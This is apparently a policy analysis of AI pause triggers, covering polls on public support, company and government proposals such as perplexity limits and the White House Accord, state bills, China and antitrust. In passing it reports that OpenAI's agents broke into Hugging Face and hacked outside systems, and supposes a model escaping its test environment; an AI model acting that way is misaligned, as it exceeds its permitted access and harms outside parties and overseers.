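A direct test of how the trigger affects support would ask each respondent about one of four proposals: a pause now, a pause now until AI is proven safe, a pause if tests reveal a dangerous ability, or a pause after a disaster. The questions would otherwise be identical, including what stops and for how long. If support is around 65%, the pollster would need about 1,400 people per version, or 5,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions.

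Without random assignment, differences between polls can come from the sample or the answer options. Even the direction of the age gap varies between polls. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. If polls can differ this much, we can learn very little from a gap of a few points between two pause questions.

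Separate polls can still support broader conclusions. Several organisations using different methods have found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Each time the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between no AI rules and a stricter option, no more than 21% chose no rules.

### How much people care

A trigger that causes false alarms needs supporters who care enough to defend it, and the polls provide weaker evidence of how much people care. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These answers cover only aims within AI policy, so they don't show how AI compares with prices or health care when people vote.

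The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but this doesn't show how important it is to them. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

Earlier polls that compared AI with other dangers found less concern about it. When YouGov asked what might end humanity, 46% were concerned about AI, against 66% for nuclear weapons and 52% each for climate change and pandemics. In the Rethink Priorities poll, only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. In a poll by the Sentience Institute, another research group, 72% agreed that AI is one of the most important issues in the world today, though it is easier to agree with that statement than to rank AI above other problems.

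### Opinion after visible events

Supporters of harm triggers expect a disaster to create the political will for a pause, and there are precedents. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, opposition to nuclear power in Germany rose from 31% to 73% within a year, according to Arlt and Wolling. The government decided to close all of the country's reactors, which had supplied about a fifth of its electricity, and the last one shut in 2023. Estimates of the cost range from €18 billion to €250 billion. Germany already had an anti-nuclear movement that could use the accident to build support. The resulting exit was permanent, with no release condition.

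In the 1990s, opposition to genetically modified food grew in nearly every EU country. Grotto, who studied the episode in 2019, links this to a series of scandals that did not involve genetically modified food. Mad cow disease had spread to humans, a major French university had an asbestos problem, and inspectors found dioxin in Belgian chicken feed. These events reduced people's trust in governments to manage biological risks.

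Public opinion can therefore turn against a technology without the proof of causation that a formal harm trigger requires. A scandal over AI in a hospital might increase support for stopping frontier training even if the hospital's software had no connection to that training. But people usually cite these two cases because opinion changed, and many accidents don't change it. The timing of the food scandals doesn't prove that they caused the opposition.

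The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a more direct test, but the available polls show no clear jump afterwards. The figures from before the break-in come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and two Economist/YouGov polls, one carried out in early May (YouGov, 2026) and the other finished on 1 June (YouGov, 2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | "Too fast" | "Too fast", leaving out people with no opinion |
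|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 75% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 65% | 74% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 65% |

YouGov's apparent fall from 71% to 65% in three weeks may be entirely due to different answer options. The early May answers add up to 100% with no one unsure, while about 12% of respondents in the later poll gave no opinion. The September figure in the last column is lower, but a different organisation asked the question, and 8% of its respondents answered "too slow", compared with 1–2% in the other polls. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll, in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

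Republicans and Democrats may have grown further apart on whether AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's two polls, 68% and then 66% of Republicans thought it was, compared with 54% in AP-NORC's September poll. The share of Democrats who thought so stayed at about three-quarters. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump had by then spoken out against slowing AI, which could have influenced Republicans, though the change of pollster could also explain the lower figure.

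Other surveys do show rising unease, but they cover periods that include much more than the break-in. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. YouGov's September finding that concerns were rising quickly came just after AI company leaders had called for a slowdown. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of public warnings. People may have been reacting to those warnings as much as to events in July.

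The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to a before-and-after study. The centre asked about 1,300 adults the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July. But the second round ended on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach and two days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, so both rounds mostly measure opinion before the incident. A third round would be needed to show whether the incident changed people's views.

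## Which triggers companies and governments accept, and why others object

Pollsters have not asked the public to choose between triggers, but companies and governments show their preferences when they sign statements or draft bills. During 2026, many endorsed having the ability to slow AI down, though far fewer accepted a rule that would require them to do so.

### The employee letter

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted "the option to buy time", because competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Signatories did not have to agree on what would make it necessary. In the personal comments, OpenAI's Leo Gao compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wants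 companies to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, says, more mildly, that coordination may become necessary, and would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. On the day of publication, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The count is rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn and the signatures from a text search. Elon Musk's xAI was the only leading American developer missing from the signatories.

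### What Amodei rejects and what he accepts

In June, Amodei proposed using a compute threshold to select models for testing and letting the government block a model based on the capabilities those tests find. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), models above the threshold would go through mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. This design fits the views of the experts surveyed in 2024.

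Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If he is right that they move slowly, legislators would have to agree on a trigger well before anyone needed it.

By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. He thinks this made little sense in 2023, when nobody could say what they would do with the extra time because models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models now provide plenty of evidence about what can go wrong. The pseudonymous researcher behind the 2023 ladder had made much the same case for pausing later, and Amodei in effect thinks that time has come. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed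 up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, though he had not set either as a condition in advance.

In November Amodei still rejected a pause, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. But he wants the government to be able to block models that present an unacceptable risk. One of his five principles would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

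That is a conditional pause on individual models. In practice it could amount to the general pause that Amodei rejects, because the government would have to stop every leading company if they all crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Amodei probably expects this to be rare, since he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a strict regulator applying Amodei's rule would keep companies paused for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

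Parekh reports that Anthropic has meanwhile paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security. Amodei calls these steps experiments. The company itself decides when the classifiers are good enough.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

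OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed something closer to a complete trigger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants companies to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and Σ means adding up over all N tokens. A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

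Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear as models reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He therefore proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them would cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. The release condition would be a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out. He has not said what the limits should be or who would enforce them.

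Perplexity would give an earlier warning than a capability test, because a developer can measure it during training. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a FLOP total misses. For that reason, a METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. But it describes a model after pretraining, so later reinforcement learning could make the model more dangerous without changing the score. Its link to harm is also weak, since even Pachocki cannot say which abilities a model with a given score will have.

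Perplexity per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, so that the values of −ln p add up to 910 for each. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their averages per token are 0.70 and 0.54. With a limit of 0.68, only the second company would have to stop. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text and neither had trained on it.

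Altman also wants limits but describes them differently. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman adds in a statement quoted in Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow. A regulator could not tell from a perplexity score alone how a model compares with people, so such a limit needs another measure. Getting companies to agree may be even harder. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and the company was bound to have difficulty getting every frontier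 developer to agree.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the White House Accord

The other leading companies have mostly endorsed slowing down in general terms. Parekh writes that Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed Amodei's September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. Meta's position is less clear. Its chief AI scientist signed the employee letter, but the letter did not commit the company to anything.

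All of these companies except Microsoft signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
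2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to make sure that their models do not hack other systems, and to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord contains no trigger for stopping. If Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, broke out of its test environment, its developer would have to fix the problem but could keep training and selling the model in the meantime. The accord sets no threshold, deadline or penalty. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

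Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the result as formal self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible laws later. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said it showed companies accepting responsibility. Internal controls are a weak substitute for a trigger if executives can ignore them. The *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

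### The legal proposals, sorted by trigger

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed something close to a conditional pause. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed the ability to shut such a model down completely, and the bill would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill. Musk supported it, and after it was amended, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

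In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom criticised the bill for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models". He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it gives nobody the power to order them to stop. These much lighter consequences may be only part of the reason Newsom accepted a size threshold, because other things had also changed, including a report from experts he had asked for advice.

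The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers could not deploy a model above that threshold without taking part in a federal testing programme, though the model would not have to reach a particular score.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, has a trigger much closer to harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, whereas Amodei's November principles call for testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before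 Congress.

| Proposal | Which models or companies | What can stop a model | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, then a court if the state sues | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Nothing | Nobody | In force |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (2025) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Failure to take part in testing | Federal government | Not law |
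| Amodei's June design | Above a compute threshold | Poor results on four risks | Federal government | Proposal |
| Anthropic's October draft | Frontier models | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Under revision |
| Amodei's November principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safeguards | Federal government | Proposal |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Nothing | Nobody | Signed |

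The word "imminent" leaves no room for a safety margin. If a court waited until tests placed a model at the dangerous level, the developer's best model would be at nearly six times that level when the order arrived, given the measurement error, pace of progress and six-month delay assumed earlier for the safety margin. An emergency order within a week would remove most of the delay but not the measurement error. The government would also need evidence held mostly by the company, so the court rule would work much better alongside the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes.

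The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said was not precise enough and would be rewritten. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's later view that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (AGORA, 2026) summarises a White House proposal that would instead override state AI laws and create no new regulators. If Congress adopted it, a state trigger such as the one in SB 27 might never take effect. But Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing.

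Amodei would also keep existing liability law, so that companies pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI rule. Liability responds to harm but does not halt development, and both he and Mowshowitz think it cannot ensure safety by itself. A company could not pay for damage far greater than its own value, so the prospect of being sued gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

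Every bill also risks becoming outdated as AI changes. A commentary in Lawfare warns that legal definitions of AI may not fit later models, which could differ greatly in capability and reliability. A fixed FLOP threshold is the clearest example, but a list of tests or dangerous abilities would also become outdated.

### China's official position

China's government has called for AI to remain under human control at all times but has not proposed a pause. That call appears in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' AI development, an objection directly relevant to American chip controls. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 adds risk assessment, testing and shared emergency responses, but neither text sets a condition for stopping development.

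These texts would be compatible with a joint trigger based on tests or incidents, but hardly with a pause that kept China permanently behind. The two governments have taken one practical step, towards a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline would not itself pause development, but the two countries would need some way to tell each other about incidents to operate a shared harm trigger.

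### Whether rivals would gain

The objection that a pause would hand the lead to a rival applies to every trigger that binds only one side. How much the rival gains depends mainly on which activities the pause stops. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow research and still keep its main advantage, which is in compute. Parrack puts that advantage at about nine to one over China, while the American lead in research is only a few months.

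Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. Larsen and Dean give the example of a cap that lowers research from 64% of a company's compute to 15%. Under that cap, the American lab would have about 80% as much research compute as a Chinese lab that still used 64% of its compute for research. If the same relationship holds, the American lab's research would be about a tenth slower, and a six-month lead would last about five years, compared with six months if the American lab stopped completely.

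The calculation unrealistically assumes that Chinese labs learn nothing from American ones. Parrack calls the lead illusory if China can steal model weights, copy algorithms or train on the outputs of American models, and argues that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. If companies paused without improving it, they could still waste the lead.

China might also pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If four companies split all of the American compute equally, each would still have 2.25 times the Chinese total. Under the same rule, each could do research about 1.5 times as fast as a pooled Chinese project, but a strict cap would leave each well behind it.

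Compute also runs finished models. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each matched China's research separately, the ratio would be 14 to 1. These advantages depend on export controls, which Amodei wants to tighten as part of his plan. Parrack takes seriously the objection that the controls could fail, which would shrink the nine-to-one ratio.

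Parrack also makes an argument that doesn't depend on China. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it appears to. This argument is plausible for a company that keeps having accidents, but it gives a careful company little reason to slow down.

### Lost benefits and lost investment

Any trigger that slows progress will delay some treatments and other benefits. Amodei takes this delay seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The usual reply is that a catastrophe would lose far more. Suppose a one-year pause delays all the benefits by a year, and a catastrophe would end them permanently. Someone who expects to enjoy them for 40 years should accept the pause if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points (1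 ÷ 40). But almost any pause would leave someone worse off if they will die this year without a new treatment.

This objection is strongest against a ban on releases, which withholds a model that already exists, as a cap on research compute does not. A very low compute limit does the most damage over time because it also stops harmless models that might have been useful.

Some critics also fear that investors would leave and not return. The limited early evidence from deliberate delays does not support this. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the company's 14-day wait and six-week delay. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, even while it postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Investors may have welcomed short delays because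 they expected the companies to continue soon. A halt without an end date could have a very different effect.

Predictability also matters to investors, who can plan around a fixed cap and watch a model's test scores approach a capability threshold. They would get no such warning of an accident at a rival company, so a harm trigger that paused every developer might deter investment more than the pause's expected length suggests.

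### Discretion, incumbents and antitrust law

A government with the power to block models could use it to punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. This is easy to imagine in Washington, where Trump's supporters have made Amodei a target. Amodei's proposal addresses the danger by limiting the power to four named risks and including safeguards against favouritism. His later principles add a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary, secret decisions. Both would still leave contested judgements, which Lifland considers unavoidable for now.

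Abuse of discretion is mainly a problem for capability triggers, especially those that require a safety case. Officials have much less discretion over a FLOP total, although they can still grant exemptions. Harm triggers fall in between, because deaths are easy to count but their cause can be disputed, as it was after the strike in Minab.

Critics also suspect that leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, sceptics read Anthropic's warnings as business strategy, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". One reply is to exempt small developers, which a compute or spending threshold does automatically. The Lawfare commentary notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to reduce the burden on companies that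 are not at the frontier.

An exemption doesn't help a challenger that is about to reach the frontier. Expensive tests take a larger share of the challenger's budget than of the leader's, and a cap set as a percentage of compute preserves the leader's advantage. If one company has four times as much compute as another and both may use 15% for research, it still has four times the research compute. A cap on the absolute amount would let the smaller company catch up, which is one reason the largest companies might oppose it.

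Antitrust law is a problem only when companies agree with each other to slow down. American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement.

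Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In his September essay, Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The safest solution is a law that requires every company to stop under the same conditions, because companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other. Companies can also legally lobby together for such a law. The regular meetings promised in the White House Accord have no similar legal protection if they turn into talks about limiting output.

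### Does opposition fall as triggers become narrower?

The pseudonymous researcher predicted in 2023 that political opposition to a pause condition would fall as the condition became less restrictive and more obviously tied to harm. Events since then support the prediction about restrictiveness. SB 1047 and SB 53 share a compute threshold and a concern with catastrophic harm, but only SB 1047, which could keep a model off the market, was vetoed. The final version of New York's RAISE Act dropped the original ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. All the companies that Trump gathered at the White House signed an accord that does not halt any AI development.

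Even some supporters of AI regulation object to broad triggers. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls the 2023 pause letter a mistake and says that several proposed laws set their compute thresholds too low.

Tying a trigger to harm has had a less obvious effect on whether it is accepted. SB 1047 explicitly defined critical harm and still failed. The break-in at Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and within weeks OpenAI asked for stricter reporting rules. But no government has adopted a rule that would stop development after a similar event. The incident seems to have increased support for action without creating agreement on a harm trigger.

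Narrowing a trigger can also create opposition from people who want a pause. Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill as too weak, and Westover and Lifland reject safety-case rules partly because those rules would trigger a pause too late. The 2023 prediction accounted for the opponents a narrower trigger would win over, but not the supporters it would lose.

Companies may accept narrow triggers mostly because they expect them never to fire. Suppose stopping costs a company $1 billion a month. A rule with a 50% chance of causing a two-month halt has an expected cost of $1 billion. A rule with a 2% chance of causing a one-year halt has an expected cost of $240 million, so a company would prefer it even though the halt would be six times as long. Its support is therefore weak evidence that it would still accept the rule when the trigger was about to fire.

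The companies have a mixed record on that test. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause nine months before it met a threshold, and xAI dropped thresholds that its newest model had just exceeded. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training when no rule required it. Both were willing to stop as long as they chose when to stop and when to resume.

This suggests that opposition depends heavily on who decides, a factor the researcher's prediction left out. Amodei's support for government blocking powers is the main exception, but he has proposed them as principles for a law that does not yet exist. SB 27 will be a harder test because its research cap would bind the largest companies from the first day.
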